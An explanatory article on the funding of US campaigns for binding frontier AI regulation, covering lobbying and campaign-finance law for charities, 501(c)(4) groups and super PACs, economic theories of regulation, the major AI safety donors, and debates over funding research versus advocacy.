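# Who pays to campaign for binding AI regulation

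## Binding rules, lobbying and the legal forms of political money

Campaigns for binding AI regulation try to persuade legislatures to put legal duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Much of this campaigning happens in the United States, where those companies have their headquarters. Campaigns need money to pay people to draft bills, brief legislators and run advertisements. Foundations and wealthy individuals have provided a good deal of it, and more recently one developer and many people who work in AI have contributed too. Other developers have spent money opposing bills that would bind them. US law treats this money differently depending on who gives it and what kind of organisation receives it.

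A binding rule is a legal duty on developers with a penalty for breaking it, whereas a company can rewrite or drop a voluntary commitment. By 2025 the major developers had published safety frameworks, which describe how they test models for catastrophic risks and what they do about the results. In the text of California's SB 53, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature says that publishing frameworks had become standard, but that not every developer reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Once the law took effect, the state could penalise a company for ignoring its framework, even if the wording had not changed.

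### A ladder of strictness

Binding rules vary in how much they take out of a developer's hands. From the mildest to the strictest, they run roughly as follows:

- Transparency: developers must publish safety plans and report incidents, but may build what they like.
- Outside audit: an independent party checks whether the developer does what its plan promises.
- Liability: the developer owes a duty of care, and a court can make it pay if it breaches that duty.
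- Licensing: the developer needs a government's permission before it trains or releases a model, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine.
- Pause: nobody may train models beyond some level of capability, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold.

The order is only approximate. A licence that an agency grants to every applicant would constrain a company less than strict liability would. Bills also tend to span several rungs, as California's SB 1047 did when the legislature passed it in August 2024. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the developer of a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to publish a safety protocol, hire an independent auditor every year and keep the ability to shut the model down. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical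 harm", which covered mass casualties and, for some kinds of incident, damage of at least $500 million. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed such a risk and allowed the state's Attorney General to sue. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

SB 53 followed a year later and was limited to transparency requirements. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), described it as mirroring New York's RAISE Act, which that state's legislature had already approved. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) identified it as the first state law to require annual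 independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. None of these laws requires a licence or imposes a pause.

All four are state measures, so Congress could preempt them, meaning override them with a federal law on the same subject. Congress can set a national standard and let states add stricter duties, or it can bar them from doing so. If it bars them, developers face one demanding rule instead of several when the federal duties are strong, but the effect is deregulation when those duties are weak or absent. Support for "a federal standard" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the standard contains.

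### Four ways to pay for politics

Direct advocacy means asking lawmakers to pass, change or reject particular measures. Most people would call this lobbying, but US tax law defines the term a little differently. In *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a legal overview for members of Congress, Chung (2025) counts both "direct" lobbying, which is contacting legislators about legislation, and "grassroots" lobbying, which is appealing to the public. The definition generally excludes nonpartisan research and testimony that a legislature has officially requested. It also excludes contact with executive agencies about their regulations, as the US tax authority explained in a letter replying to a charity's questions (IRS, 2004). A group could therefore publish a nonpartisan study of AI risk, testify about it by invitation and press an agency for tougher regulations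 without lobbying for tax purposes.

The definition matters because Congress limits lobbying by charities. It imposed that limit in 1934 and banned them from election campaigning in 1954. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected a free-speech challenge to the lobbying limit, ruling that Congress had chosen not to subsidise the speech through the tax system but had not stopped anyone from speaking. The Court also noted that a group could avoid the limit by lobbying through one kind of nonprofit, a 501(c)(4), and keeping a separate 501(c)(3) charity for everything else.

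The numbers refer to sections of the tax code. In the comparison below, the rules for nonprofits come from Chung, and the rules for election money come from two Federal Election Commission (FEC) pages, *Contribution limits* and *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*.

| Form | Who may give | What the money may do | What the public learns about large donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Anyone; gifts are tax-deductible | Lobby within limits; no support for or opposition to candidates | Amounts, but not names |
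| 501(c)(3) private foundation | Typically a few donors; gifts are tax-deductible | Fund charities and research; a tax applies to any lobbying; no support for or opposition to candidates | Names and amounts |
| 501(c)(4) group | Anyone, including companies; gifts are generally not deductible | Lobby without limit; some election work | Amounts, but usually not names |
| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions and political committees, without limit; not foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations | Spend without limit for or against candidates, but not give to them or coordinate with them | Names and amounts |
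| Hard money | Individuals, up to $3,500 per candidate per election; most established PACs, up to $5,000; not companies | Pay for the candidate's own campaign | Names and amounts |

A donor who gives to a 501(c)(4) group instead of a charity gives up the tax deduction. If a deduction saves a donor 35 cents on the dollar, giving $1 million to a charity costs $650,000, while giving it to a 501(c)(4) costs the full million. In return, the donor gets more privacy and the money can be used more freely for politics. A 501(c)(4) may do nothing but lobby, as long as the lobbying serves its stated purpose. It may also support candidates if this is not its primary activity. The IRS judges that by weighing staff time, spending and other circumstances, with no fixed percentage. Since 2020 these groups have not had to name donors on their annual IRS returns, though they must keep the names on file.

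Super PACs date from 2010. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend their own funds on elections if they acted independently of candidates. A federal appeals court then reasoned in *SpeechNow* that if independent spending carried no risk of corruption, the government had no grounds to cap contributions to groups that did only that kind of spending. But an advertisement that a group makes in cooperation with a candidate counts as an in-kind contribution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024), and is subject to the ordinary caps.

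Super PACs disclose less than the table suggests. They must report their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* noted in 2016 that the reports may not show the original source of the money. If an individual gives to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to a super PAC, the public filing may list only the 501(c)(4). The ban on gifts from federal contractors prevents an AI developer with a federal contract from giving to a super PAC, but its founder may give any amount as a private individual.

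The $3,500 limit on hard money applies separately to the primary and the general election, so one person can give a federal candidate $7,000 across the two. A billionaire is held to the same limit, while a thousand engineers could together give $7 million, all of which the candidate would control. A company may not contribute to a federal candidate from its own funds. It may set up a political action committee, or PAC, and pay its running costs, but the PAC can solicit contributions only from shareholders, executives, administrative staff and their families, each of whom may give up to $5,000 a year. These rules apply only to federal races. States set their own limits on contributions to the legislators who vote on bills like SB 53.

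### How much a charity may lobby

The 1934 law allows a charity to lobby as long as lobbying is "no substantial part" of its activities, but it does not define "substantial". Courts look at all of an organisation's work. According to Chung, they have found lobbying insubstantial where it took between 5% and 20% of spending, but the percentage alone does not decide a case. Charities therefore have little guidance on how much they can lobby without risking their exemption.

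Since 1976 most public charities have had a clearer option, the 501(h) election. A charity that files a one-page form, which Political Law Briefing (2026) notes it can do at any time, has its lobbying measured by dollars alone. The limit is a share of what the charity spends on its exempt purposes in a year, and the share falls as spending rises. The bands in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* give the following result for a charity that spends $2 million:

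| Band of spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Fourth $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total | 12.5% overall | $250,000 |

The charity may spend no more than a quarter of the total, $62,500 in this case, on grassroots appeals to the public. If it spent $300,000 on direct lobbying in one year, it would owe a 25% tax on the $50,000 excess, or $12,500. It would lose its tax exemption only if its spending, judged over four years, normally exceeded 150% of the limit, or $375,000 a year here.

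Above $1.5 million in annual spending, the rate stays at 5% until the allowance reaches its cap of $1 million, which happens when the charity spends $17 million a year. A charity with a budget of $50 million may therefore spend only $1 million, or 2%, on lobbying, and only $250,000 of that on appeals to the public. The election suits small and medium-sized organisations well, but a large one that wants to lobby in proportion to its size needs an affiliated 501(c)(4). Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had made the election.

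### What foundations may fund

Private foundations cannot make this election. Congress regulates them more tightly than public charities because their money comes from a few sources, and it has taxed their lobbying since 1969. A foundation must now generally pay a 20% tax on anything it spends on lobbying. If it doesn't correct the expenditure in time, it owes a further 100% tax. Managers who knowingly approved the spending can also owe tax personally.

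A grant that a foundation earmarks for lobbying counts as lobbying by the foundation, so the tax applies. The IRS defined earmarking narrowly in its letter, as an oral or written agreement that the recipient will use the grant to lobby. Without such an agreement, a foundation may give general support to a public charity that lobbies. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* describes a charity that tells a foundation it does a little lobbying on state mental health law. The foundation gives it a general grant, and the charity later spends the grant on that lobbying. The foundation owes no tax because the two never agreed that the charity would use the grant to lobby.

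A foundation funding a specific project may give up to the amount that the charity has budgeted for the parts of the project that are not lobbying. If a charity plans a $1 million project on AI legislation and budgets $200,000 of it for lobbying, a foundation may contribute up to $800,000. It need not ask who else is paying, so two foundations could each give $500,000 and together cover the whole project, including the lobbying. Neither would owe tax, provided neither earmarked its grant for lobbying or had reason to doubt the budget.

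These allowances apply to grants to public charities. A foundation may also give to a 501(c)(4), but it must make all reasonable efforts to ensure that the group does not use the money for lobbying, which removes most of the reason for choosing a 501(c)(4). In practice, foundations can fund organisations that argue for binding rules and do some lobbying. Money for lobbying beyond the charity limits, and for all work to elect or defeat candidates, has to come mainly from individuals and companies.

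Frontier AI developers can fund lobbying more easily than advocates of binding regulation can. A company can hire lobbyists out of its revenue, and its trade associations may lobby as freely as a 501(c)(4). People who want legislatures to bind those companies have to find money elsewhere or accept it from the companies and their staff.

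## The argument that independent donors must pay

The case for finding the money outside the companies rests on incentives. The people who make it mostly donate to AI safety work or advise others who do, and they reason roughly as follows:

1. Binding rules cost developers money, while most of the benefit goes to the public.
2. Companies pay for political work that raises their profits. They have no reason to pay for rules that lower them, and some reason to pay for their defeat.
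3. The public has more at stake in total, but each person's share is so small that hardly anyone finds it worthwhile to organise or contribute.
4. Someone outside the companies who cares about the public's share therefore has to pay.
5. A dollar also achieves more on this side, because few people give to it and developers already spend heavily on theirs.

The argument holds even if developers are honest. An executive can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still struggle to justify spending shareholders' money on a campaign that cuts profits. The argument also does not show that any particular rule is good. Someone who thinks binding rules would do more harm than good can accept its claims about incentives and still conclude that nobody should fund the campaign.

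### Why the public does not pay for itself

The claim about the public comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson pointed out that each member of a large group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped pay for it, so each has a reason to leave the paying to others. Small groups suffer less from this free-rider problem because each member has a larger stake and makes a noticeable difference. Before Olson, many economists had assumed that people with a common interest would act together to advance it.

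If a rule cost each of four developers $50 million a year and was worth $2 a year to each of 300 million people, the developers would lose $200 million a year and the public would gain $600 million, so the rule would be worth passing. If a $4 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points, that would be worth $5 million a year to each developer and would lose each resident 20 cents a year, so any one developer would come out ahead by paying for the whole campaign.

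Together the residents lose $60 million a year, three times what the developers gain, and less than two cents each would pay for an equally large campaign in favour of the rule. But a single resident has little financial reason to contribute. If $4 million moves the odds by ten points, $20 moves them by one part in two million. To someone who would gain $2 a year from the rule, that is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent. Even if the rule prevented a disaster and was worth $2,000 a year to each person, the $20 would return only a tenth of a cent, so public alarm about AI need not turn into money for campaigns.

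For a donor who counts everyone's gains and losses, $4 million buys a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of a rule with a net value of $400 million a year, which is worth $40 million a year in expectation. But the donor personally gains only the same $2 as everyone else, which under Olson's theory is no reason to pay. The argument therefore depends on donors who act on something other than their own stake and whose other interests don't conflict with supporting the rule. Donors who own part of a developer may not meet the second condition.

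George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, based his theory of regulation partly on Olson's conclusion that compact groups of producers will organise better than consumers (ProMarket, 2021). *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) also explains why elections don't correct the imbalance. Voters choose a representative who decides hundreds of questions, and it isn't worth their time to study a policy that costs each of them little. If a legislator refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone else, and the legislator cannot win on the support of people who mildly oppose each favour. Stigler's main example was the US quota on oil imports, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. He thought an informed public vote would reject it.

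Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his examples. He predicted that occupations would obtain licensing laws sooner when they were large and concentrated in cities, and later when they faced organised customers. As he predicted, states with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later, since farmers there would have resisted higher fees. But he conceded that the results across occupations were not robust, and more than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant.

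He also allowed for two ways a dispersed public can win. Majorities tend to get what they want when they feel strongly about it, and a political party may do the organising for a very large group, such as farmers. If enough people voted based on AI policy, politicians would have a reason to push for rules even if nobody funded a campaign. The free-rider argument is therefore most convincing for technical measures that few voters have heard of, such as audit requirements, and less convincing for issues that already decide votes.

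### Why a dollar might go further on the poorer side

The claim about where money has the most effect depends on how spending affects legislation. Suppose, for illustration, that a bill's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of all the money spent on it. If developers spend $99 million and supporters spend $1 million, the chance is 1%. Another $1 million from supporters would raise it by almost one percentage point, about a hundred times as much as another $1 million from developers would lower it.

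That result comes from the formula, and legislatures may not work that way. A campaign might achieve nothing until it can afford staff who know the relevant committees, in which case the first few million would be wasted unless more followed. Politicians also want more than money. In Stigler's account, an industry gives a party votes as well as resources. A cause with popular support can offer votes too, so comparing budgets may understate its strength. The argument depends on the fairly modest assumptions that extra spending by advocates still has some effect and that they are not yet near the point where returns fall off.

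### When companies want to be regulated

Stigler's work is awkward for advocates of binding rules to rely on, because his central claim was that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. If that holds for AI, binding rules may not hurt the leading developers on balance, and a donor who pays to campaign for the rules could be helping those developers.

He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that weaken substitutes or help complementary products, and help with fixing prices. Cash is often the least attractive because it draws new firms that take a share. Control of entry protects existing firms. The US board that regulated airlines, for example, had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Limits on trucks helped railroads by weakening a substitute. In the early 1930s,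 Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

Critics think Stigler pushed this too far, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of his article. In the milder view of Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, a rule can benefit the public on balance and still favour large firms (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Drug companies must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that new medicines are safe and effective, and a big company can bear that cost far more easily than a small one. After Congress tightened bank regulation in 2010, the compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. A frontier AI law could likewise make models safer while making it harder for a start-up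 to compete.

Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* how a firm can profit from a measure that also raises its own costs. If the measure hurts rivals more, they produce less and the market price rises. The firm profits when the price rises by more than its own average cost does. It does not have to drive anyone out of business, or sell at a loss for years as it would in a price war. In the earlier example, suppose that one of the four developers still pays $50 million a year to comply but gains $80 million because the rule slows its competitors. It is now $30 million better off, so a ten-point increase in the chance of passage is worth $3 million a year to it, which gives it a reason to lobby for the rule.

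Bruce Yandle came across this behaviour as a government economist. He joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and expected businesses to oppose costly rules. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, recalled that company representatives often did not object, and that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. He named the pattern after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, which provides the public justification, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal alcohol while the bars are shut. In a campaign for AI regulation, donors worried about catastrophe could provide the public justification for rules that a developer wants in order to burden its competitors.

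Companies may also back a rule because it replaces several others. Suppose ten states pass slightly different laws, each of which costs a developer $20 million a year. A federal law that overrides all ten and costs $50 million a year would save it $150 million a year. The developer would pay to pass that law, even though it would have paid to defeat it if no state had acted. Uniform rules can also favour whoever already follows them. Yandle traced this back to Magna Carta, which helped London's weavers by requiring all cloth woven in England to match the dimensions of London cloth.

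### What the argument predicts

These cases make the original argument conditional. A developer has a financial reason to support a rule if

*R* + *S* > *C*,

where *C* is what the rule adds to the developer's own costs, *R* is the profit it gains from burdens on rivals, and *S* is what it saves on other rules that this one displaces. A company should therefore favour rules that it already meets, since *C* is then close to zero.

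Transparency laws fit that description for the large developers, which already had safety frameworks. These developers would have to do a little more paperwork and face penalties for breaking their own plans, while less careful competitors would have to catch up. One would expect the large developers to support such laws, or at most oppose them mildly.

Unlike a fixed compliance cost, the cost of liability rises with the harm a developer's models might cause and with the assets a court could take. A start-up with $10 million can lose only $10 million, but a company worth hundreds of billions can lose far more. *C* is therefore large and hard to predict for the firms that could most easily absorb a fixed cost, and *R* is small, so large developers have reason to fight liability.

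It is harder to predict whether leading AI companies would support licensing. Stigler would expect incumbents to welcome it as a barrier to entry, and federal licensing of truckers seems to support him, since the number of licensed carriers fell steadily while the freight they hauled grew immensely. But those truckers held a continuing licence, and the firms already operating in 1935 could apply under a grandfather clause. An AI developer that needed permission for each new model would risk delay or refusal every time. Its main competitors, other large developers, would face the same process and might well get through it first. The leading companies would probably oppose that kind of licensing, but they might support a licence that an agency granted once and then renewed almost automatically.

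A developer that funds a campaign for a transparency law it already meets reveals little about its motives, because self-interest and public spirit would both lead it to do so. Spending in favour of strict liability, or of a licence the developer might fail to get, would count strongly against the claim that companies pay only for what serves them. Donors' money is least replaceable on these stricter measures, because some developer may be willing to pay for a transparency campaign, while a campaign for liability or licensing will probably need other funders.

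### The donors and what they fund

Few donors outside the companies can pay for such campaigns on a large scale. By far the largest is Coefficient Giving, which also works on global health, animal welfare and other causes. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, it gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, around 70% of the total for all the funders listed, and should give about $1 billion in 2026. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that most of the $7 billion it has given away since 2011 came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Much of that money passes through Good Ventures, a private foundation, so the tax on foundation lobbying limits how the couple can use it.

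Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. According to the *Bulletin*, it directed $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and may direct $350 million in 2026, although the second figure comes from doubling what it moved in the first half of the year. Its clients can give as individuals, which leaves them freer than a foundation to fund political work. For one of its own pooled funds, however, Longview looks for projects whose value a wide range of donors can easily see, and contentious political work tends not to qualify.

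Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has more explicit regulatory aims. According to the *Bulletin*, his priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres, off-switches and committees with a veto. Most of these are among the stricter kinds of rule, which developers have the most reason to resist. Tallinn's main vehicle is the Survival & Flourishing Fund, which uses a procedure called the S-Process to combine several evaluators' judgements about applicants. The fund made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Even if all of that went to advocacy, it would be less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025.

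The Future of Life Institute campaigns and makes grants, including one to the advocacy group Encode. Most of its money came from a single cryptocurrency gift worth $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. It therefore has less need than most advocacy groups to please other funders.

Other donors care less about catastrophe than about who controls technology and whom it harms now. Omidyar Network, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up, combines a foundation with a limited liability company. The company is not a charity and can pay for work that a foundation cannot. In Europe, a group of foundations pools money in the European AI & Society Fund. The fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports that it gave €2.4 million in 2025, well under 1% of Coefficient Giving's AI safety total. The fund received 325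 proposals for grants to hold those who misuse AI accountable, and funded 15, on subjects such as workers' rights, damage from data centres and the profiling of migrants. When the European Commission set out to "simplify" its technology rules, the fund paid a legal academic to identify which protections were at risk, so that its grantees could argue for them in negotiations. This campaign to keep existing binding rules cost far less than trying to pass new ones in Washington would.

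### The case for giving up the tax deduction

If foundations can do little lobbying and companies won't pay for the stricter rules, individuals are the obvious remaining source of money. Sophie Kim, an AI policy researcher, made that case in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many AI safety donors read. Kim urged individuals to redirect planned gifts from 501(c)(3) research charities to 501(c)(4) lobbying groups. Kim was also helping to found a service that would advise donors on neglected areas of AI safety.

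The post compares grants to research organisations with an advocacy group's spending on lobbying. Coefficient Giving had awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control potentially untrustworthy AI models, and nearly $40 million to MATS, a research training programme. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which Kim described as the largest safety-focused 501(c)(4), spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. Eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying that year, and OpenAI alone spent $2.99 million, up from $260,000 in 2023.

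The gap is real, but the largest figure, $105 million, overstates it because technology companies also lobby on taxes, competition law, immigration and much else. OpenAI is a closer comparison, and it spent about ten times as much as the Action Fund. The grants to research charities cover whole budgets, often for several years, whereas the $310,000 covers only one year's lobbying. Kim's post also mentions better-funded groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which received $3 million from Coefficient Giving in 2024, and Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic.

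The donor's choice depends partly on tax. From 2026, US taxpayers cannot deduct charitable gifts up to the first 0.5% of their income, and the deduction saves top earners at most 35 cents on the dollar. In Kim's example, someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity. The first $25,000 earns no deduction, and the remaining $975,000 saves $341,250 in tax. The gift therefore costs the donor the same as giving $658,750 to a 501(c)(4), which has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. For smaller gifts, tax can make no difference. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no deduction either way, because the gift does not exceed 0.5% of income. Kim warned that the sums change for people who donate shares directly, which matters because AI company employees hold much of their wealth in shares.

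Kim also cited, without endorsing it, an estimate by Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors in this field. Stein-Perlman estimated that gifts to politicians and political action committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. Only US citizens and permanent residents may give to politicians and political action committees.

Readers mostly agreed that advocacy needed more money, but several disputed the reason for the shortage. The fullest reply came from Michael Dickens, who had written in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) that policy and advocacy were much more neglected than technical research. Dickens thought the distinction between research and advocacy mattered more than the one between 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) status. Charities such as PauseAI US and Palisade, which warn the public and officials about AI risk, were also short of money, even though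 foundations could legally support them. Kim accepted much of this but maintained that the shortage was worst among 501(c)(4) groups because so many institutions could not fund them. Dickens replied that both kinds of group lacked money because most large funders disliked this sort of advocacy, and doubted that the legal barrier explained much.

If the law is the main obstacle, individual donors should favour 501(c)(4) groups, since individuals face fewer legal limits on funding them. If the obstacle is funders' preferences, a deductible gift to an advocacy charity may do as well and cost less. The grants data do not settle which it is. Kim searched Coefficient Giving's list of 158 AI grants from 2025 for the word "policy" and found three. Another reader pointed out that the search had missed several grants of over $1 million, including ones to the Center for a New American Security and the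 Centre for the Governance of AI. Kim conceded this but noted that the recipients all appeared to be charities. The grants show that Coefficient Giving was paying for policy work, but they are little evidence of whether it would pay for lobbying.

Dickens also said that donors can hardly tell which groups lobby well, because lobbyists do much of their work in private. Dickens favoured ControlAI, which briefs legislators on extinction risk, partly because it publishes so much about its work, but it was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more. Another reader suggested that the field might lack talented policy people as well as money. But a British reader with five or six years' experience in lobbying and good government contacts reported finding only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in the previous six to twelve months. One person's job search is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect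 if advocacy groups could not afford to hire.

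## The argument for funding research before campaigns

Coefficient Giving gave one reason for its preferences years before Kim and Dickens argued about them, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking, wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) that the funder mostly did not know which policies would make advanced AI safer, so it paid for research to find out and for training people who could use the answers. It also funded advocacy, but only for the few goals it already trusted, such as raising awareness of how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system is safe.

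Muehlhauser's account opens with a case where research led to a law. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up and had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of the danger, and Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Ash Carter, one of the researchers, stayed afterwards to draft a bill with the senators' staff. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads. The case supports funding research, but the study led to a law through a briefing and a drafting session, and advocacy groups spend much of their time on both.

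### Sign uncertainty

Most grants that fail achieve nothing, but a grant for policy work can also do harm by achieving a goal that turns out to be bad. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", because it is unclear whether the effect will be positive or negative. For example, tighter AI regulation in the US and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, or it might make one more likely by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

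Muehlhauser illustrated how this doubt reduces a grant's expected benefit. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. A second $1 million grant has the same 40% chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, at $50,000 each. The table shows both grants and three other levels of risk.

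| Chance of 100 units of benefit | Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 40% | 10% | 30 units | $33,333 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 units | No benefit to buy |

A funder that will pay at most $30,000 per unit should reject the second grant, even though it is twice as likely to help as to harm. Open Philanthropy used a threshold like this, although in 2020 it was still working out where to set it for AI.

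The example can also help show when research should come first. Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of passing a law, and the law has a two-in-three chance of being good, which reproduces the second grant. Suppose also that a $200,000 study could establish beforehand whether the law is good, so that the donor pays for the campaign only if it is. On average, the donor spends $867,000 and gets 40 units, at about $22,000 each, which is less than half the cost per unit of campaigning without the study.

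This depends on the study producing an answer before the opportunity passes. If the study is inconclusive and the donor campaigns anyway, each unit costs $60,000. If the chance of passing the law falls below about 26% during the study, the donor would have done better to campaign at once.

Research had settled little by 2021. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, and found very little agreement on which would do more good than harm (*A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, 2021). They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, and there may have been less consensus than a few years earlier. Good studies were also hard to commission, because few people had the right background and the problem was difficult to divide into parts that others could work on.

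Muehlhauser advised building careers and credibility to prepare for an "AI crunch time", when governments and companies would make the decisions that mattered most. If such a period came before 2100, Muehlhauser thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Those years have now begun, and several US states have already passed laws on frontier AI, so waiting for better research is riskier than it was in 2021.

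It is also harder to tell whether some kinds of rules would do more good than harm. A transparency law that doesn't work will mostly create useless paperwork. Licensing could do much more to prevent a disaster, but it could also hold back careful developers while careless ones abroad catch up. So the strict rules that most need independent donors' money are also the ones whose effects are hardest to predict.

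### How a campaign can backfire

Advocates can also damage their cause while asking for a good law. In 2022 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker concerned with AI and other long-run risks, explained why the fund set a much higher bar for projects that deal with policymakers than for policy research. Such a project might promote a harmful policy, turn the issue into a partisan one, or persuade officials that people who worry about the long-term future are incompetent or unpleasant to work with. It might also discourage better advocates from starting later, because they would think someone was already doing the work. The manager could recall only three grants in the preceding year for work that involved policymakers.

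Another worry is that a badly designed regulator could last for decades, because Congress has historically fully repealed less than one law per two-year term on average. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, gave the same permanence as a reason to lobby Congress. A new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, whereas a statute would probably still be in force when it was needed. A bill's drafters can limit how long it lasts by including an expiry date.

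First impressions matter because legislators' staff have so little time for AI. Green-Lowe estimated that a typical congressional staffer could spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about it. An advocate who wastes that time may hurt the next advocate's chances. But if safety advocates stay away, company lobbyists will probably take up that time instead.

One critic of the fund's approach thought the political process would filter out most bad ideas, since a bill needs support from many people with different interests. The critic also noted that Carrick Flynn's 2022 run for Congress hadn't made concern for the long-term future a partisan issue, even though he ran on effective altruist themes with support from two of the largest Democratic donors. But Flynn lost in the primary, so Republicans never had to run against those ideas. The fund manager agreed that most grants were unlikely to produce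 harmful laws or partisanship, since only an unusually successful project would do either. The manager's more basic objection was that the rejected projects had little to offer, because the policies they promoted didn't seem very good.

Applicants had trouble answering such concerns. According to *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (2022), several said they were told that their projects carried serious risks the fund could not specify, or that an anonymous person had vetoed their projects. Funders need at least a rough estimate of a risk's size to weigh it against a project's benefits. If they reject projects over risks they can't describe, they may be turning down work that would pass Muehlhauser's test.

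### From research grants to advocacy

Open Philanthropy's early grants largely followed its stated approach. Muehlhauser's 2020 account lists 37 grants since 2015 that were at least partly for AI governance, 17 of them from 2020. Most went to universities, think tanks, individual researchers and careers advice. They included a 2018 grant to Oxford University for the political scientist Allan Dafoe's work and a 2020 grant for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the university. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made what was reportedly its largest grant up to then, to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which both campaign, also received money, but Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of each grant to the institute supported governance work of any kind.

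By April 2023 Muehlhauser was ready to name some policies. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, wrote that "much has changed" and proposed, among other things:

- licences for developing frontier models and for assembling large clusters of AI chips
- safety tests, including some by an independent auditor
- mandatory reports of certain incidents
- clearer liability for harm caused by AI
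- a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly

These ideas went well beyond transparency, but Muehlhauser offered them as personal opinions, not as Open Philanthropy's policy. Any of them might do more harm than good, and as far as Muehlhauser knew, nobody had worked one out in enough detail to implement it. Muehlhauser also disclosed an unpaid seat on Anthropic's board.

Open Philanthropy later supported organisations that lobby, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4) group in Washington with a charity arm, the Center for Responsible Innovation. Open Philanthropy's grants list includes $3 million over two years for the charity's general support. Kim's post lists the same amount for ARI itself in 2024, which may be the same grant. It matters which organisation received the money because the law limits how much charities can spend on lobbying. If the charity's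 entire budget were $1.5 million a year, the 501(h) rules would cap its lobbying at $225,000 a year. However, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had made large grants for both ARI's charitable work and its 501(c)(4) work.

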